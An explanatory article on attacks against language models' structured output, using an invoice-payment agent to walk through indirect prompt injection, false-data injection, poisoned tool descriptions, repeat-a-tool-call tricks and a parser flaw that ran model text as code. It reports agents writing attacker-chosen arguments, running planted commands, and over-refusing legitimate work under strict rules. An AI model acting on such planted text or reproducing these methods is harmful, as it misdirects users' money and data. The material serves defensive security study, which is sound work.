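# Manipulating the structured parts of a language model's output: tool calls, citations and the systems that trust them

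## How a model's reply becomes an action or a citation

In many products, software reads part of a large language model's reply before any person does. Depending on what it finds, the software makes a payment, opens a file, follows a link or displays a footnote. The part that software parses is the model's structured output. Manipulating structured output means altering it, or how software reads it, so that the resulting action or citation serves an adversary instead of the user.

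MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, provides the closest thing to a standard definition in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE's *LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation*, technique AML.T0067, describes adversaries using prompts to alter components of a model's response and so "make it appear trustworthy to the user", which helps them keep operating in the victim's environment unnoticed. The listed components are links, recommended follow-up actions, the metadata of retrieved documents, and citations, which have their own entry, MITRE's *Citations*.

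That definition stresses the deception of a person. An adversary can also deceive software, which does not judge trustworthiness and needs only a field it can parse. The adversary does not always need a prompt, since whoever controls the connection can rewrite a reply after the model has finished it. *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, an entry in a list of risks from the application security foundation OWASP, covers model output that goes to other software components without enough checking. Because prompt input can control that output, OWASP compares the practice to giving users "indirect access to additional functionality".

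### One payment, from request to bank

The accounts clerk at a small company asks an agent to pay the March invoice from a supplier, Harrow Print. An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop so that it can take several steps towards a goal. This program, called the orchestrator, sends prompts to the model, parses the replies and runs the tool calls it finds in them. A tool call is a structured request that names a software function and gives its arguments, which are the named values to run it with.

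The orchestrator begins by building the context, the text that the model will read. The context contains the clerk's request, the text of the invoice, any earlier messages, and a tool description for each available function, which tells the model what the function does and how to fill in its arguments. OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, explains that the service injects these descriptions into the system message, the part of the prompt that normally holds the developer's own instructions. *SchemaFill* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) writes the whole prompt as P(x, c, T), where x is the request, c the conversation so far (including earlier tool results) and T the catalogue of tools. The model therefore receives the clerk's words and the supplier's words as parts of one sequence. Labels mark where each part came from, and training teaches the model to weigh the parts differently,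 but the model can still draw on any part for any value it writes.

It then generates the call one token at a time, a token being a short piece of text such as a word or a few digits:

```json
{
  "name": "pay_invoice",
  "arguments": {
    "payee": "Harrow Print Ltd",
    "account_number": "40718826",
    "amount": 4180.00,
    "reference": "HP-0317"
  }
}
```

OpenAI's guide divides the exchange into five steps: the application sends a request that lists the tools, receives a tool call, runs code with the call's arguments, sends the result back to the model, and receives a final answer or further calls. No money moves until the third step, when the orchestrator reads the name `pay_invoice`, decodes the arguments and hands them to the company's payment software. Chen and colleagues describe the tool call as a contract between model and runtime, which software can execute "without another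 semantic interpretation step". Developers want this property, but an adversary can use it too. Unless somebody adds a check, no component compares account number 40718826 with Harrow Print's real one.

The values also depend on one another, because the model generates each field based partly on the earlier ones. Chen and colleagues measured this on BFCL, a function-calling benchmark. They kept the layout of each call from the model's ordinary output, had the model fill in each value without access to the others, and counted the responses that now differed anywhere from the original. Among 200 responses with at least eight parameters, the share that differed rose from 3.0% after the first value to 49.5% after the eighth. The differences were not necessarily errors, and the experiment involved no adversary, but it suggests that planted text that changes the payee may also change the account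 number that follows.

The company in the example wrote its own payment tool, but it could have used a third party's through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which outside servers offer tools and their descriptions to an agent. MCP is widely used. Model Context Protocol (2026), the release post for the July version, reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification's chapter on tools, defines two central messages. The agent's software sends `tools/list` to get each tool's name, its description in ordinary language and the declared form of its arguments from a server. It then sends `tools/call` with the name of the chosen tool and the arguments. The specification requires servers to validate all tool inputs, but only recommends that a person be able to refuse a call and that the software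 show the person the arguments first.

The July version also removed sessions from the protocol. A server that has to remember something between calls, such as a batch of payments being prepared, can return an identifier, which the model copies into its next call as an ordinary argument. The maintainers found that this works better than hidden session state because the model can see the identifier and carry it from tool to tool. As a result, another value that the server acts on now passes through text the model writes.

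Citations work in a similar way. Suppose the clerk asks whether Harrow Print has raised its prices, and the orchestrator puts several labelled documents into the context. The model writes a sentence and ends it with the marker `[S2]`, which it generates like the rest of the sentence, by predicting what comes next. Software then looks up the label in its list of documents and displays a title and a link. The lookup confirms only that the list contains a document with that label. It does not compare the sentence with the document, so a correct title and a working link can appear beside a claim that is not in the document.

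### What a schema guarantees

The orchestrator can parse a reply only if the reply has the expected shape. A schema defines that shape by listing the fields, the type of each and which are required. The schema for `pay_invoice` might require all four fields, forbid any others, and specify that the amount is a number and the account number is a string of eight digits.

Training a model to follow schemas reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports that training alone brought a new model to 93% on the company's own benchmark of schema-following, and that adding constrained decoding raised the score to 100%. To constrain decoding, the service first converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for building valid text. After every token, the inference engine finds which tokens the grammar allows next and sets the probability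 of all others to zero. For instance, the grammar allows an opening brace at the start of an object but not halfway through a field name.

The arithmetic is short. Let p_t(v) be the probability that the model gives to token v at step t, and let V_t be the set of tokens that the schema permits there. Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, writes the constrained probability as

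$$q_t(v) = \frac{p_t(v)\,\mathbf{1}[v \in V_t]}{\sum_{u \in V_t} p_t(u)}$$

The indicator in the numerator is 1 for a permitted token and 0 for any other, and the denominator rescales the permitted tokens' probabilities so that they sum to one.

Masking removes malformed continuations but preserves the relative odds of the well-formed ones, including any shift caused by the context. In an invented example, the model assigns the first token of the amount a probability of 0.50 for "4", 0.10 for "9", 0.30 for a quotation mark and 0.10 for a letter. The schema requires a number, so masking removes the quotation mark and the letter and rescales the remaining 0.60 to 1. This raises "4" to 0.83 and "9" to 0.17, which keeps the odds between them at five to one. If a sentence hidden in the invoice had swapped the two preferences, with 0.50 on "9" and 0.10 on "4", the same rule would raise "9" to 0.83.

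*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that every output that reaches its end marker under such a mask belongs to the grammar, but the mask cannot make the model reach that marker. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) likewise describes masking as a guarantee about the decoding procedure, one that covers neither termination nor correct meaning. Developers meet the same limits in practice. The guarantee in OpenAI's current guide, *Structured Outputs*, covers required keys and permitted values from a fixed list, but the guide says a reply may still break the schema if the model refuses the request on safety grounds or reaches the token limit before completing the object.

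Masking can also change values, because it works one step at a time. *Attention Meets Reachability* cautions alongside its proof that masked sampling does not, in general, give the same distribution as sampling freely and keeping only the valid replies. Suppose a model opens with token *a* 60% of the time and with *b* 40% of the time, and that only a tenth of what it would write after *a* is valid, while everything after *b* is. If we kept only the valid replies, 87% of them would open with *b*. The mask leaves *b* at 40%, because both openings are legal when the model chooses, and then forces replies that began with *a* into continuations to which the model gave low probability. Something similar could happen to the payment. If the schema demands eight digits and the invoice prints a long international account number that begins with letters, the mask forbids the true number. Any completed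 call will then contain eight digits, which may match no account or a stranger's.

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) found that models produce valid JSON more reliably than correct values, even when nobody is trying to cause errors. All 21 models tested produced valid JSON in more than 84% of cases, but none exceeded 80.4% accuracy on the values. Schema enforcement barely changed that accuracy in a test of three models on 115 items drawn from audio, where the effect ranged from a loss of 0.7 percentage points to a gain of 3.3. That test was small and its inputs were hard (accuracy never exceeded 27%), so it is weak evidence about how models handle invoices, but its results are consistent with the arithmetic above.

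The schema is itself text that the model processes, so whoever names its fields has some influence over what the model puts in them. Le tested this by changing one field's name from "steps" to a full-sentence instruction to solve the problem step by step and show all reasoning. The decoder forced that name into the output before the value, so it influenced the value. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, the change had a statistically distinguishable effect on all seven models tested. Five improved, including Qwen2.5-7B, which rose from 81.3% to 89.1%, and two got worse, including Llama-3.2-3B, which fell from 60.5% to 48.5%. On a second benchmark, most effects were too small to separate from noise. All the models were open ones with at most 14 billion parameters.

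An orchestrator has reason to check the form of each call again, because the mask may not have been in force. In OpenAI's newer programming interface, if a developer leaves the strict setting unspecified and the schema does not meet strict mode's requirements, the service falls back to best-effort calls and marks the tool as non-strict in the response. The older interface is non-strict by default. NVIDIA's *Structural Tag (Guided Decoding for Tool Calls)* describes several similar gaps in a system that companies use to run models themselves. By default, one supported engine ignores the constraints. Some model formats have no constraint builder, and for these the system generates unconstrained output instead of rejecting the request.

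### Form, value and origin

There are three separate questions to ask about a field: whether it is well formed, whether its value is acceptable, and who determined that value. The rest of the subject depends on keeping these questions separate, because a good answer to one can easily be mistaken for an answer to another.

Form needs nothing beyond the schema and the reply. Both "40718826" and "55209134" are strings of eight digits, and a parser accepts either.

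Software needs facts from outside the reply to judge the value. It could compare the account number with the company's register of suppliers, and the amount with the purchase order. If the supplier is in the register, the comparison catches a substituted account number no matter who substituted it. But if Harrow Print is a new supplier, the register has no entry for it, and the only account number available may be the one on the invoice, which is the document an adversary would alter.

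Origin concerns how the value got there. The digits might come from the invoice, an email presented as a correction to the invoice, a sentence in a tool description, or a service that edited the reply on its way back. The JSON object looks the same in every case because it has no field for where its values came from. A record of a value's sources, called its provenance, has to come from outside the object.

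A tool call can also have correct values but the wrong origin. For example, text in an unrelated email might lead the agent to pay Harrow Print's April invoice three weeks early. The payee is genuine, the account is the one on file and the amount matches the purchase order, so every check on values passes, but the clerk never asked for the payment. OpenAI's guide advises developers not to have the model fill in arguments that their code already has, which settles the origin of those fields without any analysis. A company with Harrow Print's account on file could drop `account_number` from the schema and have its own program supply it. The model would still choose the payee, and that choice would determine which account receives the money.

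### Where an adversary can stand

An adversary who wants to change the Harrow Print payment can work from four positions, each with access to a different part of the route.

An attacker who writes content that the model reads needs the least access. Anyone who can send the company an invoice or an email can put text into the agent's context. Text planted in such content that changes what the model does is called indirect prompt injection. The attacker never touches the company's software and relies on the model to write the false account number.

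A tool's publisher supplies the description and schema that the orchestrator passes to the model, and receives the arguments when the call runs. The MCP specification requires clients to distrust a tool's annotations, the optional properties that describe its behaviour, unless they come from a trusted server. It also allows a server's list of tools to change, so a tool's description may change after someone has reviewed it. Tool names need only be unique within one server, so two servers could each offer a `pay_invoice` tool, and the specification leaves it to the agent's software to tell them apart.

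A relay, also called an API router, is a service between the agent and the model provider that can read and rewrite requests and replies. Its operator can alter a reply without influencing the model, so the orchestrator can receive a different number even if the model correctly wrote 40718826.

The last position is that of a user with a legitimate account on the same agent or tool server as the victim. If the agent keeps a shared memory or document store, what this user writes there can later enter the clerk's context. The user may also lack permission to make payments while the agent has it, which is the indirect access that OWASP describes. With MCP's new identifiers, someone who learns the identifier of another customer's payment batch can also try it in their own call. Under the specification's guidance, servers should treat an identifier as conferring no rights and check on every call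 whether the caller may use it. A server without authentication can't make that check, so anyone who holds the identifier can use it. For such servers, the guidance is to make identifiers hard to guess and let them expire.

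## How outsiders get the model to write a false argument

An attacker who sends the company an invoice can't edit the call to `pay_invoice`, and neither can an attacker who publishes a payment tool. Each has to supply text that leads the model to write the wrong value. Such text can work because of how the model computes a value.

As before, let x be the clerk's request, c the conversation so far (including the invoice) and T the catalogue of tools. Suppose the model has already written some arguments, a, and now has to write a value v that consists of the tokens v₁ to vₙ. The probability that it writes v is

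$$p(v \mid x, c, T, a) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(v_i \mid x, c, T, a, v_1, \dots, v_{i-1})$$

Every factor depends on the whole context. Nothing in the formula makes `account_number` depend only on the invoice, or prevents a calendar tool's description from affecting a payment. Training can make a passage's influence very small, but it does not create a rule that lets the passage affect one field and not the next.

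Nor can the developer keep outside text away from the arguments, because the agent needs it. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The agent learns the file's identifier only from a search result, so a tool result has to supply an argument. The same search result might also contain a request to send a copy to a stranger. The paper therefore separates what induced a call from what permits it:

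$$\text{Induced}(c_t, O_i) \not\Rightarrow \text{Permitted}_U(c_t \mid \mathcal{X}_{<t})$$

Here c_t is the call at step t, O_i an earlier tool result, U the user's request and 𝒳 the legitimate steps so far. A tool result can lead to a call that the user did not allow. In the Harrow Print case, the clerk's request lets the agent take an account number from the invoice, but not add a second payment because the invoice says to. This distinction is easy to apply when planted text would widen the task, but much harder when the text falsifies the very information the clerk asked for.

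### An instruction in the invoice

The most familiar method is to plant an instruction. The attacker adds a sentence to the invoice, in a place a person would probably overlook, instructing any agent that reads the document to use a different account. If the model follows the instruction, it writes the attacker's account number into an otherwise ordinary tool call.

Many tests of indirect prompt injection have used a more conspicuous goal, such as changing a password or sending an unrequested message. A defence can look for the extra call. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), which classifies injection attacks along nine dimensions, points out that this check can miss an attack, because an expected payment call can still send money to the wrong account. In another of its examples, the user asks for a summary of a $500 invoice, and the planted instruction has the agent report $50 without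 taking any extra action.

The same classification separates attacks by whether the attacker wants the user's task to succeed. A supervisor may notice a missing report if the attacker diverts it, but nothing is missing if the attacker has it sent to both of them. Invoice fraud fits neither category neatly. The task fails because the money goes to the wrong place, but the clerk sees a completed payment with the right payee, amount and reference. The clerk may not learn of the problem until Harrow Print sends a reminder some weeks later.

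The attacker may also be someone the company already deals with. In *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a vendor or other legitimate participant tampers with a decision that it can expect its own document to inform.

A small change may be easier to induce than a large one. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, built a benchmark around this possibility. In one task, a banking agent has to set up a recurring payment, and the correct call schedules 50.0 to a named account on 1 April. A conventional attack tells the agent to change the user's password. The new attacks tell it to schedule the same payment a day later, or to send 51.0 instead of 50.0. Gong, Wang and colleagues call these near-target attacks because the result resembles the correct call.

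A plausible explanation is that a slightly wrong answer starts out closer in probability to the correct one. Gong and colleagues used one model to compare the probability of each attack's desired answer with that of the correct answer to the same question. For answers with a small error, the median gap in average log-probability was 53% to 74% narrower than for the conventional attacks. They measured this on text answers, not tool calls. If it also holds for arguments, the planted sentence only has to shift the odds between two values to which the model already assigns a fairly high probability.

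### A false value with no instruction

The attacker can also leave the instruction out. Someone who has broken into Harrow Print's email, or who can produce a convincing copy of its invoice, changes only the number, from 40718826 to 55209134. When the clerk asks the agent to pay the invoice, the model correctly copies the number it finds there. A human clerk with no other source for the number would type the same digits.

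An attacker can corrupt a tool call without the false value appearing in it. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to transfer half the cost of a team dinner to a colleague. The attacker plants a false correction to the bill. The agent chooses the right tool and the right colleague, but it halves the false total and sends the wrong amount. Searching the arguments for the attacker's figure would find nothing, because the model wrote a number derived from it.

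Several common defences are poorly suited to catching a false account number. Some classifiers flag incoming passages that look like commands to the model, but an account number is not a command. Developers also train models to follow the user's instructions and ignore instructions in documents. Such a model still has to use the facts in a document to pay an invoice. Another defence has a second model check whether the proposed call fits the user's request. A call to pay Harrow Print's March invoice fits the request even if the account number is false.

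Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, express the difference formally. They divide what the model reads into instructions I, trusted data D_T and untrusted data D_U. Trusted data includes details that the software itself fills in, such as the sender of an email, while the email's body is untrusted. The attacker adds some text, D_A, to the untrusted part. An injected instruction succeeds when the model behaves almost as if that text had been among its instructions:

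$$\text{LLM}(I, (D_T, D_U \,\|\, D_A)) \approx \text{LLM}(I \,\|\, D_A, (D_T, D_U))$$

In what they call agent data injection, the model behaves as if the text had been among the trusted data:

$$\text{LLM}(I, (D_T, D_U \,\|\, D_A)) \approx \text{LLM}(I, (D_T \,\|\, D_A, D_U))$$

For instance, a stranger's email might contain text laid out like a separate email from Harrow Print. The mail software records one message, but the model may treat it as two and take the account number in the imitation as the supplier's own. The changed number on the invoice requires neither kind of confusion, because the model correctly treats it as invoice content and the clerk told the agent to act on the invoice.

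Choi and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out simulated banking, email, travel and workplace tasks. Their agent used GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. Planted instructions achieved the attacker's goal in 0.2% of 935 attempts, while false data did so in 49.1% of 108. An input classifier flagged 326 of the instructions and none of the false data. A checker that compared the agent's actions with the user's request allowed 94 of the 108 data attacks and referred the other 14 to a person. It identified the planted data as the problem in only one of those 14 cases, so a person reviewing the other 13 would have received a misleading reason for the alert.

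The weakness also appeared in three products, the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. The user told the agents to apply only a fix from the project's maintainer, but they mistook an attacker's public comment for a maintainer's and ran the attacker's command. By default, the agents asked the user before running a command, but the explanation they displayed was based on the same mistake. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports.

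All 108 attacks relied on a disguise, so these figures do not show how often a plain altered account number would succeed. The reason the classifier failed also applies to that case, because a bare number gives it even less to detect. Catching the substitution requires something other than searching for instructions, such as comparing the number with the company's supplier register or tracking where it came from.

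### A half-filled record

*Data-Structure Injection (DSI) in AI Agents*, from Zenity Labs, part of a company that sells security for AI agents, proposes a name for a related technique. The attacker places a partly completed structure, such as a JSON object with some fields missing, in the model's context. The model has seen many such objects in training and tends to continue them. The fields already filled in narrow what the model is likely to add, so the attacker who wrote them has some control over what it adds.

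In the payment example, a document might contain text that looks like the start of a payment record. Even without telling the agent to do anything, this text could shift the odds between values that the schema allows, like the planted sentence in the earlier example of the amount's first digit.

Zenity Labs distinguishes three variants. In schema exploitation, the model makes a legitimate call but adds fields that the developer never intended. A schema that forbids additional fields would block this if the service enforces it. In argument exploitation, the model fills in a value with text that other software later treats as a command, so the attack depends on that software as well as the model. In workflow exploitation, the model follows a whole sequence of steps that the attacker wrote instead of the original sequence.

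There is less evidence for this technique than for the others. The post reports working demonstrations on ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and shows a coding assistant that reads a project's introductory file, encrypts the user's code and sends the key to a remote server. It gives no success rates, so readers cannot tell whether the attack usually works or the post shows only selected successes. The category also overlaps with agent data injection, which would include a planted record that imitates trusted data, and with ordinary prompt injection, which would include a record that contains an instruction. "Data structure injection" is therefore best read as one company's label for a tendency of language models rather than an established class of attack.

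### Tool descriptions

A tool description is a better place than an invoice for an attacker to put malicious instructions. Model developers expect documents from strangers to contain such instructions and train their models to resist them. A tool description usually sits in the system message, and a model can't use the tool if it ignores the description.

*Subverting Tool Arguments* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAFT, an attack that changes one tool's description but not its schema or code. In the paper's opening example, a user asks an agent to summarise a project report. The altered description leads the model to give the file-reading tool the path of a private key instead of the path of the report, and the tool reads that file as designed.

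The attacker in this set-up knows what the tool does, which arguments it takes and what description the agent normally sees. They cannot change the user's request, the system's other instructions or the model, and they never see real requests. But they can guess what users are likely to ask and test descriptions on their own model. The attack succeeds only if the agent chooses the attacker's tool, possibly over harmless alternatives, and writes the exact value the attacker wants.

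The attacker starts with a list of arguments and the value wanted for each. For Harrow Print it would have a single entry, `account_number` with the attacker's number. Let d be a candidate description and q₁ to qₘ the requests that the attacker expects. The score s(qⱼ, d) is 1 if the agent responds to request qⱼ by calling the attacker's tool with every listed value, and 0 otherwise. The attacker wants to maximise the average score

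$$S(d) = \frac{s(q_1, d) + s(q_2, d) + \dots + s(q_m, d)}{m}$$

and may choose only among descriptions that still read as natural accounts of the tool. In words, the attacker wants the plausible description that produces the false argument for the largest share of the requests they expect.

Dai and colleagues compared GRAFT with nine baseline attacks on three public datasets. The baselines included fixed templates, methods that search for effective wording, and attacking models trained by reinforcement learning. The 109 tasks covered 33 MCP servers, and each task had three test requests that were not used to refine the description. The table gives averages over six models and counts only attacks that also passed the filters.

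| Dataset | Tasks | Does the user state the value? | GRAFT | Best baseline |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| MCP Security Bench | 16 | No | 93.8% | 71.9% |
| MCP-SafetyBench | 18 | No | 81.5% | 63.9% |
| MCPTox | 75 | Yes | 63.8% | 38.0% |

The paper's headline attack success rate on MCP Security Bench is 95.32%, with descriptions that average about 70 tokens. This figure also includes two models trained to resist prompt injection, and the attack succeeded on every task with both. The rate is less precise than its decimals suggest, because there are only 16 tasks and each one changes a model's rate by more than six percentage points.

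The middle column of the table matters more for the payment. The description has to override a value that the user's request states, as in "read this file" followed by a path, but only has to fill a gap when the request leaves the value open. The clerk named Harrow Print but gave no account number, so the payee is better protected than the account number, which decides where the money goes. Stating the value was still far from a reliable defence, since the attack succeeded 63.8% of the time even then.

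The filters that Dai and colleagues tested, commercial scanners among them, did not stop the attack.

Length limits hindered some of the baselines. According to the paper, OpenAI rejects tool descriptions of more than 1,024 characters, or roughly 250 tokens, and the attacking models often wrote more than that. The paper reports that one of them, CTH, falls from 81.2% to 31% on MCP Security Bench when it has to write shorter descriptions. That comparison appears to overstate the limit's effect, because the first rate is from before filtering and the second is from after it. The effect is still substantial when both rates are measured after filtering, with CTH falling from 68.8% to 31% and the average over eight models falling from 72.7% to 45.5%.

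Training a model against the attack also helped, but it made the model worse at choosing tools when nobody was attacking. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on examples of GRAFT's descriptions paired with correct and incorrect calls. On new examples, the attack's success rate fell from 84.4% to 37.8%. The model's accuracy in choosing tools without an attack fell from 93.3% to 78.0%. Its score on a test of general knowledge hardly changed, so the loss was specific to choosing tools.

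All these results assume that somebody at the company has installed the attacker's tool, or that the attacker has altered the description of a tool already in use. Dai and colleagues suggest that an attacker could copy a popular tool and publish the copy on a public registry, but they did not measure how often people would install it. Their success rates therefore apply only after a step that may be rare in a company that reviews its tools.

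The assumption also determines when the attack is useful. A publisher who runs the code behind `pay_invoice` could ignore the arguments and pay themselves without influencing the model. A poisoned description helps an attacker when only the text has changed and the code still works as intended, or when the tool runs on the victim's machine and the attacker wants it to open a file of their choice. It may also help conceal the cause, because the company's log would show an ordinary call made by its own agent.

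Whoever writes the schema has a similar opportunity, because Le's experiment with a renamed field showed that a schema's wording can change the values a model writes under constrained decoding.

### How well current models resist

Models have become much better at ignoring crude instructions. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* provides a baseline from older models, reporting how often attacks succeeded against agents without a defence. On AgentDojo, planted instructions succeeded in 15.8% of 3,528 attempts against GPT-4o-mini and in 33.3% against Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. On AgentDyn, where tasks depend more on information found along the way, the rates over 5,202 attempts were 16.1% and 30.9%. The paper does not count how often tool results induced calls. These rates are minimum figures for that, because an attempt counted as a success only if the call ran and had an effect that the user had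 not authorised. Calls that only looked something up did not count.

Choi and colleagues found a much lower rate, 0.2%, for GPT-5.2. The two studies used different attacks and formatted the tool results differently, so the ratio between their figures means little, but it is clear enough that the rate has fallen.

An attack success rate can also be low because the model is too unreliable to carry out the attacker's task, rather than because it refuses. In the same study as the GPT-4o-mini results, only 4.0% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B, but between 19% and 35% of its tool calls failed, and many runs broke down before the attack could take effect.

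Gong and colleagues tested more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, and found that resistance depends on what the attacker asks for. They tried each attack three times and counted it as successful if any attempt worked. Near-target attacks succeeded more often than conventional ones against all seven models, whether the models were answering questions about documents or acting as agents. On the document tasks, the success rate rose by 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points for incorrect answers and by 1.7 to 17.3 points for harmful ones. Meta-SecAlign-70B, which Meta trained to resist prompt injection, followed 3.2% of the conventional attacks and 36.7% of those that asked for a slightly wrong answer.

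The finding suggests that a model processing the invoice may change a date or an amount even if it would refuse a document's instruction to change a password. But part of the difference could come from the benchmark's design. The model that wrote the near-target attacks was given the correct answer for each task, while the conventional attacks came from existing collections and were written without it. A fraudster who wrote the invoice would realistically have that advantage, because they know the amount on it, but an attacker who plants text on a web page is less likely to.

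Where the malicious text appears also makes a large difference. *CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents that work with software controlled by somebody else, such as another team's test server, and placed the same malicious text in three locations. With GPT-5.4-mini, the text succeeded 8.9% of the time in a static file, 35.6% in a log and 93.3% in an error report returned after the agent's own action. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 2.2%, 57.8% and 97.8%. An agent that has just received an error is trying to fix it, so advice about the error looks like part of its task. In the payment example, the closest equivalent would be a payment server's reply after a failed transfer.

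The attacks succeeded in 94.8% of 3,000 trials across five models in the researchers' test environment. They succeeded less often against finished products, but still more than half the time (61.3% on Codex and 58.7% on Claude Code). General warnings in the prompt did little to stop them. Explicit rules against particular operations reduced the attacks considerably, but the agents then refused a good deal of legitimate work. The attacker in these tests controls a running service that the agent has to consult, which is a stronger position than being able only to send an invoice.

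It is hard to estimate any one company's risk from these tests. Gong and colleagues turned the models' reasoning off or set it to low, and added no defence around the agent, which may have made the attacks look more effective than they would be in a well-configured product. But they also fixed the attacks in advance, whereas a determined attacker would adapt them to each model. For tool calls, they checked whether the model requested the wrong action, not whether the action went through. Fu and colleagues measured harm to software projects, so their rates may not apply to payments. GRAFT's targets included recent models such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen3.8-27B, but not the largest models from the leading developers.

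The most important omission is the simplest fraud, in which someone changes the account number on an invoice without planting instructions or disguising the false data. Gong and colleagues and Fu and colleagues used planted instructions throughout, and Choi and colleagues used disguised false data. None of them measured how often a current model pays the altered account. The authorisation scheme in *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* also does not protect against a model merely relying on false data, because ordinary tasks require it to rely on data. A better model might flag an account number that differs from last month's, if last month's invoice is in its context. If it isn't, the model has nothing to compare the number with, and greater resistance to instructions will not help.

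## How parsers and serialisers turn model text into commands

The attacks on the Harrow Print payment have so far put a false value, such as the wrong account or amount, in a call that the agent was going to make anyway. Planted text can do more harm if a program that handles the reply treats a value as a command. The attacker may then be able to start a payment that nobody requested or run code on the company's server.

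A program that recognises commands only by their form will treat ordinary data as a command if the data has that form. An orchestrator runs a tool call because the text has the form of one. Similarly, a chat window may fetch every image linked in a reply, a behaviour researchers used in EchoLeak, their attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot.

SQL injection is the best-known example. SQL is a language for querying databases. Suppose the company's accounts software looks up a supplier by inserting the name a visitor types into the text of a query. A name that contains a quotation mark can end the value early, and the database parses the rest as part of the query. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the query and the values separately. The database parses the query without the values, so no value can change what the query does.

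A language model has no equivalent. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns that current models don't enforce a security boundary within a prompt. ADS's *NCSC warns mistaking AI vulnerability could lead to large-scale breaches* (2025) says that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is, because the remedies for SQL injection depend on separating data from instructions.

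The comparison therefore fails for the model, but it holds much better for the software that reads the model's reply. Parsers, converters and storage libraries are ordinary programs, so their developers can build in the separation that the model lacks.

In SQL injection the attacker types the harmful characters, but here the model has to write them. That makes the attack less certain to work, because the model may refuse or get a character wrong. It also makes the attack harder to filter, because the model could write the characters from a description without them appearing in the invoice.

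### Recognising a call

Before the orchestrator, the software that runs a model's tool calls, can run a call, it has to find one in the model's reply. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates an attack on this step called Repeat-After-Me. The attacker writes a tool call in the format the orchestrator recognises, choosing the tool and arguments, and asks the model to repeat it word for word. When the model does, the orchestrator finds a well-formed call and runs it.

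The published transcript shows an agent built with the LangGraph framework and running Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The agent had two tools with alarming names, but both were harmless stand-ins that returned a fixed list. Its only protection was an instruction in the system prompt to decline dangerous requests.

The researchers first asked the model to repeat a call to a missile-launching tool. The model refused but quoted the call in its explanation. LangGraph found no call in that reply, so nothing ran. The researchers then described the request as hypothetical and asked for only the quoted text. The model replied with just the call, and LangGraph ran it at once with the exact argument the researchers had written. After the tool returned its result, the model wrote that it couldn't help with launching missiles.

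Ignoring calls that appear in the middle of prose therefore makes a parser less likely to run a quoted call by accident, but it does little to stop an attacker, who can ask the model for the quotation on its own. In the second reply, LangGraph received the same structured call it would have received if the model had chosen the tool itself, so it could not tell the two apart from the call alone. Some models begin their calls with a reserved marker, which makes accidents even less likely, but an attacker may be able to get the model to generate the marker too.

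To exploit this, an attacker would need to know the format of the company's calls and get the agent to reproduce some text. For example, the clerk might ask the agent to copy the payment terms from an invoice in which the attacker has written a call to `pay_invoice` in place of the terms. If the agent's reply contained only that call, it could start a payment, and the clerk might then read a message declining to make the payment.

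The transcript shows only a user overcoming a refusal, because the person typing the requests was also the attacker. The paper's threat model also covers text from documents and other tools. Ananto and colleagues report the same behaviour in five more frameworks: Microsoft's Agent Framework and AutoGen, Google's ADK 2.0, Amazon's Strands, and CrewAI. They give no success rates and no separate results for these five. The demonstration is good evidence that frameworks will run such a call once they receive it, but it gives little indication of how often an attacker could get a more capable model to write one.

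A check between finding the call and running it could have prevented the result. The orchestrator could ask the clerk to approve the payment, or compare it with the clerk's request. Ananto and colleagues reported the missing check to LangGraph's maintainers. They also conclude that tools should treat their arguments as untrusted even when they arrive through the orchestrator, and the paper's larger survey of tools starts from this conclusion.

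### Converting an argument

Once the software has found a call, it has to turn each argument from text into a value that a program can use. The characters `4180.00` may have to become a number, while `40718826` has to remain a string of digits. JSON makes this fairly easy because it puts quotation marks around strings but not numbers. Qwen3-Coder, an open model for programming, writes its calls in a tagged format similar to XML, so the parser has to look up each value's type in the schema.

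vLLM, an open-source program for running models on one's own servers, gained a parser for this format in July 2025. The parser contained a serious flaw, which the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists as CVE-2025-9141. Miggo, a security company, traced it to the way the parser dealt with values it didn't recognise. If a value was not of a standard type and the parser couldn't read it as JSON, the parser passed it to `eval()`, a Python function that runs a piece of text as code.

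The developers may have wanted to accept values in Python notation, such as a list of single-quoted strings, which is not valid JSON. `eval()` can read such a list, but it will also run an expression that opens files or starts other programs.

According to OSV's advisory *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026), the flaw was reachable only if the server's operator had enabled tool calling and selected the Qwen3-Coder parser. The schema also had to omit the argument's type or give one that the parser didn't recognise. Any user with an account on the server could then run code there by getting the model to write that code as the argument's value.

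The attack's need for an untyped argument was probably a small obstacle for such a user, who could list a tool with one in their own request and ask the model to fill it in.

The schema for `pay_invoice` declares the account number as a string, so the parser would not have passed it to `eval()`. If the company's developer had left out the type, an outsider with no account might also have been able to exploit the flaw by planting text in an invoice. The advisory mentions only users with accounts, but the parser would have treated the value the same way no matter who had influenced the model.

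The code would also have run before the orchestrator received the call, so asking the clerk for approval or comparing the account number with the supplier register would have come too late to stop it, even if the company never made the payment.

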